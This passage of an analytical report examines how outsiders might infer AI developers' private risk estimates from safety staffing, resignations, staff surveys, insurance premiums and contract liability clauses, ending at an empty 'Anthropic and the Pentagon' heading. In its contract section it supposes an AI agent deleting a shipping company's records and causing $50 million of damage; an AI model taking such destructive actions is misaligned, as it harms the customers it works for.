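Outsiders seldom have the numbers for such calculations. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical employees worked on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure. It reported "10+" and described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes, so OpenAI's list of eight subteams and projects doesn't show how many people work on safety there. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI didn't return the questionnaire, so this is weaker evidence than an answer of zero would have been.

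Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of effort. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. A safety team with plenty of computing power could therefore do far more than a team of the same size without it. But people still have to check the results, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

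### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

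Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company acquired more, because "secured to date" fixed the total at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 three years later (both figures invented), the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2%. The wording also left unclear whether the team would have the 20% throughout the four years or a fixed amount spread across them.

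The refusals are better evidence of management's beliefs than the promise, because they came when other teams wanted the same chips. A refusal can also set an upper limit on management's estimate of the risk. Suppose the team had asked for $50 million of computing power that management agreed would cut the risk of a $20 billion accident by a tenth. Refusing would imply that management put the risk below 2.5%. If management thought the research wouldn't work, the refusal would set no such limit.

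In the year OpenAI made the promise, Leike put the chance of doom at 10% to 90%. He and the managers who allocated the chips may have disagreed about the danger or only about what the research could achieve. Either way, an outsider who took Leike's estimate as OpenAI's would have expected the team to get a much larger budget than it reportedly did.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation would invest $25 billion in curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation would start with at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026. We can't infer anything about its view of AI risk from the total without knowing how it divides the money between the two areas. The money also belongs to the foundation, so spending it on safety doesn't take chips away from the company's products.

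### What a resignation reveals

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned after four months, but he told Axios that he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and said he left over the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. His resignation is therefore evidence of what he expected. A resignation over a particular decision, such as an order to ignore a failed test, would have been better evidence of what management believed.

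Other departures are more ambiguous. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its pledge to pause. Many commentators suspected that the company had compromised on safety. But NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that Sharma warned in his letter of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Someone could write that letter while thinking that AI was no more dangerous than several other problems.

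Leaving can also turn out to be profitable. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. The founders' new company was worth more than $1 trillion within six years. They couldn't have known that in 2021, but people who leave to start a rival risk less than people who leave the industry.

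An outsider who wants more than one person's opinion can compare departure rates. If a fifth of the safety staff leave in a year and only a tenth of the other researchers do, something about the safety work is probably driving people out. The cause could be fear, a bad manager or better offers elsewhere. Former employees' silence is weak evidence that they were content, since some have signed agreements not to criticize their employer. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has actively enforced such an agreement.

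Departures also change the mix of views on a team. If half of a 100-person safety team is very worried, and 20 of the worried members and 5 of the others leave, the worried share falls from 50% to 40% even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Worried staff and a company that carries on

Employees can also object without leaving. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and an engineer who put the chance of disaster at only 1% could reasonably have signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

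The letter shows that many staff wanted a way to slow down that their employers had not provided. This can happen even when everyone at a company is conscientious. Shareholders would lose no more money from extinction than from bankruptcy, so a company that acts only in their financial interest may take a risk that all its employees would reject.

Suppose a launch needs 100 engineers, all of whom privately think it is too dangerous. The company can replace up to ten who refuse, and anyone who refuses loses $1 million in shares. An engineer who refused alone would lose the money without stopping the launch, so all 100 keep working, though they could have stopped it by refusing together. An outsider who saw a fully staffed launch might wrongly conclude that none of the engineers was worried.

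The company doesn't need to plan any of this. Very worried people may not apply, or may leave because they feel ignored, and those who stay may each see only a small part of the risk. But if staff keep working because they expect a more reckless company to take their employer's place, the company isn't overriding their judgment.

At Anthropic, staff views are not independent of management's. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as saying that Amodei leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. If 1,000 employees have formed their views from the same talks, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent judgments would be, though it may still be good evidence of what Amodei tells them in private.

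### Asking the staff

In October 2026, Anthropic published a survey of its employees, giving outsiders a direct measurement to compare with these inferences. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the staff survey was an internal poll that ran from August 9 to 12 and drew 1,334 responses from all departments. The results were unweighted, so departments with higher response rates counted for more. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

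The response rate also depends on which headcount is used. Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in late November, which would put the rate at no more than 27%. But the company was smaller in August, when the survey ran. If its headcount was growing steadily at a rate that would triple it in a year, it had about 3,600 employees then, and about 37% of them answered.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
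|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

A low response rate leaves room for error. If 37% of employees answered and 91% of them expected a Nobel-level discovery, the true share among all employees could be anywhere from about 34% to about 97%, depending on what the others think. The extremes are unlikely, but staff who are excited about AI may have been more eager to answer.

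The survey results on capabilities match what we would infer from staffing. Employees expect AI to do most of their own work by 2030, and managers who hire fewer junior engineers are acting as if AI can do more of the work. But the managers may have been responding to what AI could already do, so their hiring is weaker evidence of what they expected by 2030. Coxon's fear of AI that improves itself also makes more sense at a company where people expect such rapid progress.

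The survey can't confirm or contradict any inference about the risk of disaster. Its questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. Two employees could answer them all identically even if one put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 50%. Park notes that the survey report describes the answers as the employees' own, not as Anthropic's plans or official forecast, so they don't directly measure management's beliefs even about capabilities.

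A survey asking employees about danger would also need good questions. Anthropic used a different staff survey, about how people used its models, to support its February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

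A more useful survey would ask each employee for the probability of a specific harm by a specific date, such as an AI-related incident that kills more than 50 people before 2030. Asking separately about extinction would avoid the vagueness of Amodei's stated range. Reporting senior staff's answers separately would also test Samuel Marks's impression that they are more worried than their colleagues.

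## Reading insurance

An insurer has more reason to estimate AI risk carefully than employees answering a survey do, because it loses money if it guesses too low. An insurance policy also specifies which harms it covers and for how long, so an outsider who knows the price can use it to estimate the probability of those harms. But the price mostly reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk, so an outsider has to infer the developer's estimate from how much cover the developer chose to buy.

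### From a premium to a probability

Suppose a developer buys a policy that pays up to $300 million a year for harm caused by its models. The most the policy will pay is its *limit*, and the yearly price, here $12 million, is the *premium* (both figures are invented). The insurer plans to spend 60% of its premiums on claims and the rest on staff, commissions and profit. It therefore expects to pay

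$12 million × 60% = $7.2 million a year

If every claim used up the whole limit, the yearly chance of a claim would be

$7.2 million ÷ $300 million = 2.4%

Many claims are smaller than the full limit. If the insurer expects claims of about $30 million each, the same $7.2 million would pay for roughly one every four years and leave nothing for a full-limit loss. So 2.4% is the highest chance of a full-limit loss that the premium could cover.

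The 60% is also a guess. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers usually aim to spend 40% to 60% of premiums on claims. At 40%, the ceiling in the example falls to 1.6%. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also gives typical prices for several kinds of cover. The last column of the table applies the 60% assumption to those prices.

| Type of cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Highest yearly chance of a full-limit loss |
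|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Technology companies' errors | 0.3% to 3% | 0.18% to 1.8% |
| Catastrophes caused by frontier AI | 6% to 10% | 3.6% to 6% |

The AI prices come from Trout's conversations with insurers about what they would charge if the law required such cover, and they apply only to limits of a few hundred million dollars. Insurers also charge more when they don't know the odds, so a high price for an unfamiliar risk may reflect uncertainty rather than a belief that a loss is likely. If insurers expected to spend only 20% of these premiums on claims, the ceiling would be 1.2% to 2%.

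The premium also doesn't reflect how far a loss might exceed the policy's limit, because this insurer would pay the same amount for a $300 million accident as for a $300 billion one. Harms that the policy excludes don't affect the premium.

### What the buyer's choice adds

A risk-neutral developer would pay $12 million only if it expected at least $12 million a year in covered losses, equivalent to a 4% chance of losing the full $300 million. The insurer's estimate was at most 2.4%. So a developer that buys the policy either expects more losses than its insurer does or will pay extra for certainty. Most buyers probably want certainty, and some have little choice. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as "practically a prerequisite" for selling AI to large businesses.

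How much cover a developer buys is more informative than whether it buys any. Suppose a risk-neutral developer with $300 million of cover can add another $100 million for an extra $2 million a year. If it accepts, it must think there is at least a 2% chance of losing more than $300 million. If it declines, it must think the chance of losing $400 million or more is below 2%.

A cautious developer would buy insurance even at a lower estimate of the risk, so the 2% floor may be too high. The ceiling still holds, because a cautious developer would decline only if it thought the loss was very unlikely. Refusals are therefore more reliable evidence than purchases, provided the developer would have to pay the uninsured loss itself.

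### Nuclear accidents and the Price–Anderson Act

Economists have used insurance premiums to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. Trout recounts that in the industry's early years, American utilities mostly refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what the industry would owe the public after an accident. The cap stood at $560 million until 1982, and amendments in 1988 raised it to $7 billion.

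The economist Anthony Heyes described the later arrangements in the magazine Regulation (2002). Each operator had to buy $200 million of private insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, the owners of all 103 reactors would share the excess, up to about $88 million per reactor. Total coverage was about $9.5 billion, while credible estimates of the damage from a serious accident were in the hundreds of billions.

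The liability cap is a subsidy because it saves nuclear operators the cost of insuring the damage above it. No insurer sold that cover, so it had no market price. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the price from the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident.

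Let D be the damage that one reactor does to its surroundings in a year, in millions of dollars. In a later, corrected version of the calculation, the two pieces of evidence are

average of min(D, 160) = 0.28

P(D ≥ 10,000) = 0.0000008

The first line means that the insurer expected to pay $280,000 a year per reactor. The second means that an accident costing $10 billion or more had a chance of 8 in 10 million per year. To fill in everything between and beyond these points, the researchers used a log-logistic curve,

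P(D > d) = 1 / (1 + e^a × d^b)

and chose a and b to fit the evidence. This type of curve came from other researchers' theory of how a series of independent failures turns into a serious accident. Once they had the curve, Dubin and Rothwell could estimate the average damage above the cap and what it would cost to insure.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) commented on the earlier paper in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They found a misreading of the insurance contracts in that paper, which overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. They give the corrected figures in a later article, *Capping Environmental Liability*.

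| Estimated subsidy per reactor per year | With the $560 million cap | With the $7 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |

The insurer paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that it paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. Under that assumption, a $1 billion accident cost the insurer nothing, so smaller accidents had to account for the whole premium. This raised the estimated frequency of accidents at every level of damage, including those above the cap. An outsider who thought a developer's $300 million policy covered only accidents smaller than $300 million would make the same mistake.

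Even a correct reading of the contract leaves the cost of large accidents almost unknown. The insurer would pay $160 million for any accident that did more damage than that, and it expected to pay $280,000 a year in total, so it can't have put the chance of such an accident above about 1 in 570 a year. If it put the chance at exactly that and each of these accidents did $600 million of damage, the average damage above the $560 million cap would be $70,000 a year. If each did just under $10 billion, the average would be about $16.5 million a year, more than 200 times as much, for the same premium.

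Heyes and Liston-Heyes found similar sensitivity when they studied a reactor at Darlington, Ontario. Canadian law capped the operator's liability at C$75 million, and insurance cost C$125,000 a year. Because expert opinion on the worst case varied widely, they tried ten combinations, with damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion and a yearly probability of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. The estimated subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. Raising the assumed damage a hundredfold multiplied the subsidy by at least 150, but raising the probability tenfold at most about doubled it.

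The weak effect of probability is suspicious. A 1-in-a-million chance of a C$10 billion accident adds only C$10,000 a year to average damage, yet the researchers' estimate of average damage in that case was C$10.4 million, so almost all of it came from the shape of the curve. The fitting method may be partly responsible. As the article describes it, the researchers divided the curve's prediction by the target for each piece of evidence and looked for a curve whose two ratios multiplied to about one, which a curve can achieve by overshooting one target and undershooting the other.

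Heyes later called both sets of American estimates, including the one he had co-written, "at best, unreliable". The method assumes that the insurer knows the true odds and sets the premium accordingly, but he argued in Regulation that the insurer and the public suffer from "symmetric ignorance". He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fact sheet from NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, cites a 1975 government estimate of $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor per year, less than a hundredth of Dubin and Rothwell's $60 million.

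Nuclear insurers at least study the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each premium based on what the inspections find. Trout adds that nuclear insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of paying other insurers to take it, which suggests growing confidence in their prices. But this is still evidence of what the insurers believe. If a nuclear operator privately thought its reactor was ten times as dangerous as the inspectors did, its premium wouldn't reflect that.

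### Insurance bought before a flotation

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, offers a more direct test of whether buyers reveal what they know. Managers taking a company public may know that its shares are overpriced. If so, they should expect the price to fall and shareholders to sue, which gives them a reason to buy more cover.

Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002), in *Managerial Opportunism?*, obtained confidential records of the amount and cost of D&O insurance at 72 companies that went public between 1992 and 1996. Shares in companies that bought more cover performed significantly worse over the next three years. This fits the idea that managers knew something investors didn't and that their insurance revealed it.

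The study's advantage is that the researchers could check the managers' apparent beliefs against what happened later. But 72 companies is a small sample, and insurance may also have helped cause the poor results, because managers who don't fear lawsuits may take less care with shareholders' money.

A Canadian study, *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?*, found no sign that managers were exploiting private knowledge. The best predictor of a company's D&O cover was what it had bought the year before, and its finances and governance had no apparent effect. The two results may both be right. A company going public has to decide how much cover it needs for a new kind of shareholder, while an established company can renew last year's policy. If so, a developer's insurance is most informative just after its circumstances have changed.

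Anthropic is going through such a change. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses rising D&O costs. But costs can rise because insurers charge more for the same cover, which would reflect the insurers' worries. To apply the test that Chalmers and colleagues used, an outsider would need to know how much cover Anthropic's managers chose and compare it with the cover at similar companies. Even then, an unusually high limit would suggest only that managers expected the share price to fall, which could be because of weak sales rather than an AI disaster.

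### What OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with help from the insurance broker Aon. The figure came from people familiar with the policy, but another person told the newspaper that the amount was much lower, according to a Reuters summary by Dey. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it faced. Reuters could not verify the report.

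Nobody reported the premium, so outsiders can't calculate even the insurer's estimate of the risk. The reported limit of $300 million is small for OpenAI. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put the money OpenAI had raised from investors at $60 billion, 200 times that limit. OpenAI could pay a $300 million claim without insurance, so it may have bought the policy to satisfy customers.

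Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission, and the Financial Times reported that some of the money would come from its own funds. Sellers, citing the prospectus, confirms that insurance did not cover the full settlement. Even if OpenAI's policy covered copyright claims and the $300 million figure was right, the policy would have paid only a fifth of a settlement that size.

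Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build AI models. The shortage seems specific to AI, because insurers can write much larger policies for other customers. Trout estimates that airlines and nuclear operators can buy single policies in the low billions of dollars, and that combined cover for one company can reach about $20 billion.

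EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) gives two reasons why insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. They don't have reliable data on AI incidents, and they fear that the losses could be enormous. Either reason would make an insurer reluctant even if it didn't believe that a disaster was likely.

### Exclusions for AI

Most insurance policies did not mention AI when Trout wrote in December 2025. Brokers expected those policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen by then, such as false statements by chatbots. But insurers had begun adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

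Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how specialist insurers and start-ups were starting to fill the gaps in coverage by January 2026. Allen (2026), however, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are withdrawing broadly and that the government should act. The market was still divided in September, when Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policy wording did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

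An exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that an insurer thinks the risk is high. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favor, so an insurer might exclude AI to avoid covering something it never priced. The exclusions also apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, such as a law firm with a chatbot, not only to AI developers.

The exclusions that matter most for catastrophes have little to do with AI. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The policies also limit the payout for a single incident, often to far less than their total cover. A developer with $300 million of cover might therefore receive only a fraction of it after one large accident, or nothing if an exclusion applies.

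### Captive insurers

Dey also reports that OpenAI had discussed setting up a *captive insurer*, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which holds the money separately and uses it to pay claims. The risk stays within the same group of companies unless the captive buys its own insurance.

Having a captive insurer is little evidence that a developer is afraid. Large corporations commonly have one because it costs less than buying cover on the market, lets them write their own terms and requires them to share less information with outsiders. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are also growing quickly because of physical risks to AI data centers. A developer could therefore set one up only to cover physical risks, such as a fire in a server hall.

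A captive's accounts would be much more useful. On the open market the insurer sets the premium, but the group sets a captive's premium itself, so it could reflect what the developer knows about its own models. Suppose a captive promises to pay up to $500 million for accidents caused by the developer's models, charges $20 million a year and expects to spend 90% of that on claims. By the earlier method, the group puts the yearly chance of a full-limit loss at no more than 3.6%. Tax rules and insurance regulators can push the premium up or down, so an outsider would also need to know how the company calculated the premium.

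Setting money aside reveals less. If a developer puts $500 million into a fund for lawsuits, it may think that a $500 million loss is almost certain, or that a $5 billion loss has a 10% chance. The October 2025 reports do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### When insurers could regulate AI developers

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more, or refusing to cover those that lack basic safeguards. Trout concludes that these efforts are most likely to outweigh the carelessness insurance encourages in the case of catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers can already punish a developer for an unreliable product by going elsewhere, but the victims of an attack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the developer.

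Trout doesn't expect this to happen without a law. An insurance requirement with limits of about $100 million, many permitted exclusions and no restriction on captives would achieve little, because the largest developers would insure themselves. Trout prefers a rule that requires only a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a financially strong outside insurer.

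Insurers would probably not offer that much voluntarily. Trout's contacts suggested that coverage would start to become unavailable not far above $500 million. The government could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which its customers own, or force existing insurers to share the risk. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026, written with Trout and a third author) develops the idea of a mutual that would review incidents and pool safety research. Trout and Dattani have worked for the same AI insurance company, which could benefit from a larger market, although Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 paper.

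Under such a law, buying insurance would no longer be evidence of a developer's beliefs, since every covered developer would have to buy it. The premiums could become better evidence, because a specialist with $2 billion at stake would have reason to study the models closely. In a mutual, developers would also price each other's risks. If one company had to pay twice as much as a similar-sized rival, outsiders would learn something about how risky industry experts thought it was.

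Premiums today reflect a developer's risk much less precisely. Trout accepts other scholars' view that insurers will struggle to judge the technical risk at a particular AI company and rely on rough indicators, such as its size and the industries it serves. Two developers of the same size could therefore pay the same premium even if one was far more careful.

Insurers have a mixed record of anticipating large losses. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of that year's premiums on claims. They had expected large attacks, charged for them and excluded the worst cases. But insurers that covered business interruption lost heavily in the COVID-19 pandemic because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. An AI insurance premium reflects only the dangers that the insurer has thought of.

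AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for risks that ordinary insurers can't cover. These bonds pay investors extra interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors accepted five percentage points more than the interest on a safe bond for a one-year bond that would lose all its value in a disaster, that would imply they put the chance of disaster at roughly 5% or less. Unlike most insurance premiums, this price could be public, but it would reflect investors' beliefs rather than developers'.

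### Four readings of a thin policy

A developer with little insurance might not be worried, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Reading | What it implies about the developer's estimate | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low fear | It is low | The developer declined reasonably priced cover for losses it would have to pay itself |
| High price | It is below the level at which the cover would be worth buying | Insurers made expensive offers and the developer declined them |
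| No supply | Nothing | The developer asked for more cover and insurers refused |
| Limited liability | Nothing | The developer declined cover only for losses larger than it could pay |

The reports about OpenAI suggest that it was worried about lawsuits, since a company that expected to win its cases cheaply would have had little reason to consider setting investors' money aside. No comparable report describes a developer trying to insure against a pandemic or an attack on infrastructure, so developers may still have little fear of those harms.

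A high price could explain why even a worried company buys little insurance. If a year's cover cost 8% of the policy limit, a risk-neutral developer would decline it unless it put the yearly chance of a full-limit loss at 8% or more. It could therefore refuse cover while estimating that chance at 5%, which most people would consider alarming. But nobody has reported what insurers offered OpenAI or Anthropic, so it isn't clear that either refused anything.

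The evidence for a lack of supply is better. Kalinich's remark, EconoFact's account and Trout's conversations all support it, and Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its insurance may not be "sufficient". These sources are not fully independent, because EconoFact relies partly on the Financial Times report that quoted Kalinich. If insurers set the limit, an outsider can infer almost nothing from its size about what the developer believes.

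Limited liability matters when the harm could exceed the company's value. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and could cause a $100 billion accident. If it put the yearly chance at 1%, full insurance at a fair price would cost $1 billion a year. Without insurance, its owners would lose at most $10 billion in the accident, so their expected loss would be $100 million a year. If it put the chance at 5%, insurance would cost $5 billion a year to spare the owners an expected loss of $500 million. The owners would do better to refuse insurance at any probability, so we can't infer their estimate from their refusal.

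Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*, because a court can't collect more than the company has. An essay in Lawfare lists being judgment-proof as one of three main reasons AI companies spend too little on safety. Trout was less convinced. In 2025 a sudden bill for $20 billion would probably have bankrupted several AI start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Trout also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

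Anthropic's value has since passed $1 trillion, so limited liability is now a weaker explanation for why it lacks insurance against a $20 billion loss. That explanation still applies to an accident that does several trillion dollars of damage, which is more than any developer could pay.

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's thin cover is therefore that insurers would not offer more, though high prices may also have contributed. An outsider who took the $300 million as a measure of OpenAI's fear would be mistaking the insurers' decision for OpenAI's.

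### Copyright claims and catastrophe

Much of the evidence about developers' insurance concerns copyright claims over books and articles that companies have already copied to train their models. The cost of these claims depends on how many works a company used, whether courts consider the copying lawful and how much they award for each work. It would be the same whether the resulting model was harmless or dangerous.

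Suppose two developers each think there is a 50% chance of losing a $1 billion copyright case, but one puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty accident at 0.01% and the other puts it at 10%. If both are offered a policy that covers copyright and excludes mass-casualty accidents, they have the same reason to buy it and would choose the same limit, even though their estimates of accident risk differ by a factor of a thousand.

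Insurers' decisions have the same problem. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, an insurer might refuse to cover another developer because it expects more such cases. EconoFact notes that one was pending against OpenAI and another began against Meta in May 2026. That refusal would not show that the insurer had considered whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

Insurance is least informative about extinction, because there would be nobody left to pay the claim or receive the money.

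For smaller catastrophes, the best evidence would be an insurance policy that covers one named harm and that no customer, lender or law required. If a developer chose to pay $6 million a year for $100 million of cover against biological attacks carried out with its models' help, that would imply, assuming the developer is risk-neutral, that it puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 6% or more.

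## Reading contract terms and positions on liability

A developer that can't insure against a loss may still be able to leave its customers to bear it. Five kinds of contract clause determine who pays.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| Liability cap | Sets the most that one side can recover from the other |
| Indemnity | Commits one side to pay the other's losses when an outsider makes a claim |
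| Exclusion | Rules out a type of loss, such as lost profits |
| Use restriction | Forbids the customer to use the product in certain ways |
| Exit right | Lets one side suspend or end the service |

Suppose a customer offers an extra $1 million a year if the developer will pay in full for a failure that would cost $500 million. A risk-neutral developer would accept if it thought the yearly chance of that failure was below 0.2% and refuse if it thought the chance was higher. Its decision would therefore reveal whether its estimate was above or below 0.2%. But most customers sign a standard contract without negotiating, so outsiders rarely see an offer like this.

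### What three developers accept and refuse

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, and a form Google uses to sell cloud services to public bodies through resellers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| What the developer pays without a cap | Indemnities | Indemnities; losses from gross negligence or willful misconduct | Indemnities; death, injury and property damage from its negligence; fraud; infringing the customer's intellectual property |
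| What its indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| What the customer must indemnify | Its inputs and any breach of the use rules | Its content, its own applications and any breach of the agreement | Its own materials and any breach of the use rules |

Suppose a shipping company pays $2 million a year for an AI agent, which then deletes its records and causes $50 million of damage. Under any of the three contract forms, the company would normally recover no more than $2 million. OpenAI would owe more if it had been grossly negligent. Anthropic applies its cap even to negligence and to losses it could have foreseen.

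All three developers promise to pay in full when someone sues a customer over intellectual property. They can't think copyright claims are always small, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. They might think claims against customers are rare, because that suit was against Anthropic itself. Customers' bargaining power is a better-supported explanation. By the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Anthropic had followed Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering this protection. A customer who could get it from six other companies had little reason to buy from one that refused.

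Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose the promised protection if they ignored safety filters, modified the output or should have known that it infringed someone's rights. OpenAI also makes users responsible for whatever its agents do on their behalf.

Google's unlimited liability for deaths is weak evidence that it thinks its products are very unlikely to kill anyone. The form covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, government buyers can demand better terms than most customers, and some legal systems forbid companies to limit liability for negligent deaths. Google also bars "High Risk Activities", meaning uses that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage, such as operating weapons. This removes many of the situations in which it might have to pay.

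We can infer little from the ban about Google's view of today's AI. Google (2019) already made customers solely liable for the results of such activities. According to *Google Cloud Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026. That change shows that Google's lawyers were thinking about agents, but they may only have been adding a new product to an old rule.

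### Why a cap says little about danger

If developers set their liability caps according to danger, we would expect the caps to change as models became more capable. But OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already had the same limit of 12 months' payments and an exception for gross negligence. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* sets a cap of only $1,000, though a shop's feed is no more dangerous than a frontier model. Companies outside AI use such clauses too. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) counts similar provisions at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks and gives the retailer Target as an example.

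A developer could also want a cap because one flaw in a model can affect all its customers at once. If 10,000 customers each lost $5 million, the total would be $50 billion. A cautious developer that thought such a flaw was very unlikely might still refuse to cover a $5 million loss for each customer, because it could not survive paying them all.

These caps would do little to protect a developer after a catastrophe, because they bind only the people who signed the contract, and the victims of a biological attack could still sue. Anthropic's customers promise to pay for claims that arise when they break its use rules, but a terrorist with a business account could not cover the damage from a pandemic. Standard terms are therefore mainly evidence of how developers handle ordinary commercial losses.

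### Ending a contract with Cursor

Exit rights are more informative when a developer gives up revenue to use one. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

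The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, which would explain it without any fear of an accident. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed, proposing to cut off access on November 12, eleven weeks later. A developer that expected Cursor to cause serious harm would probably have looked for a faster way to end its access.

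### Anthropic and the Pentagon

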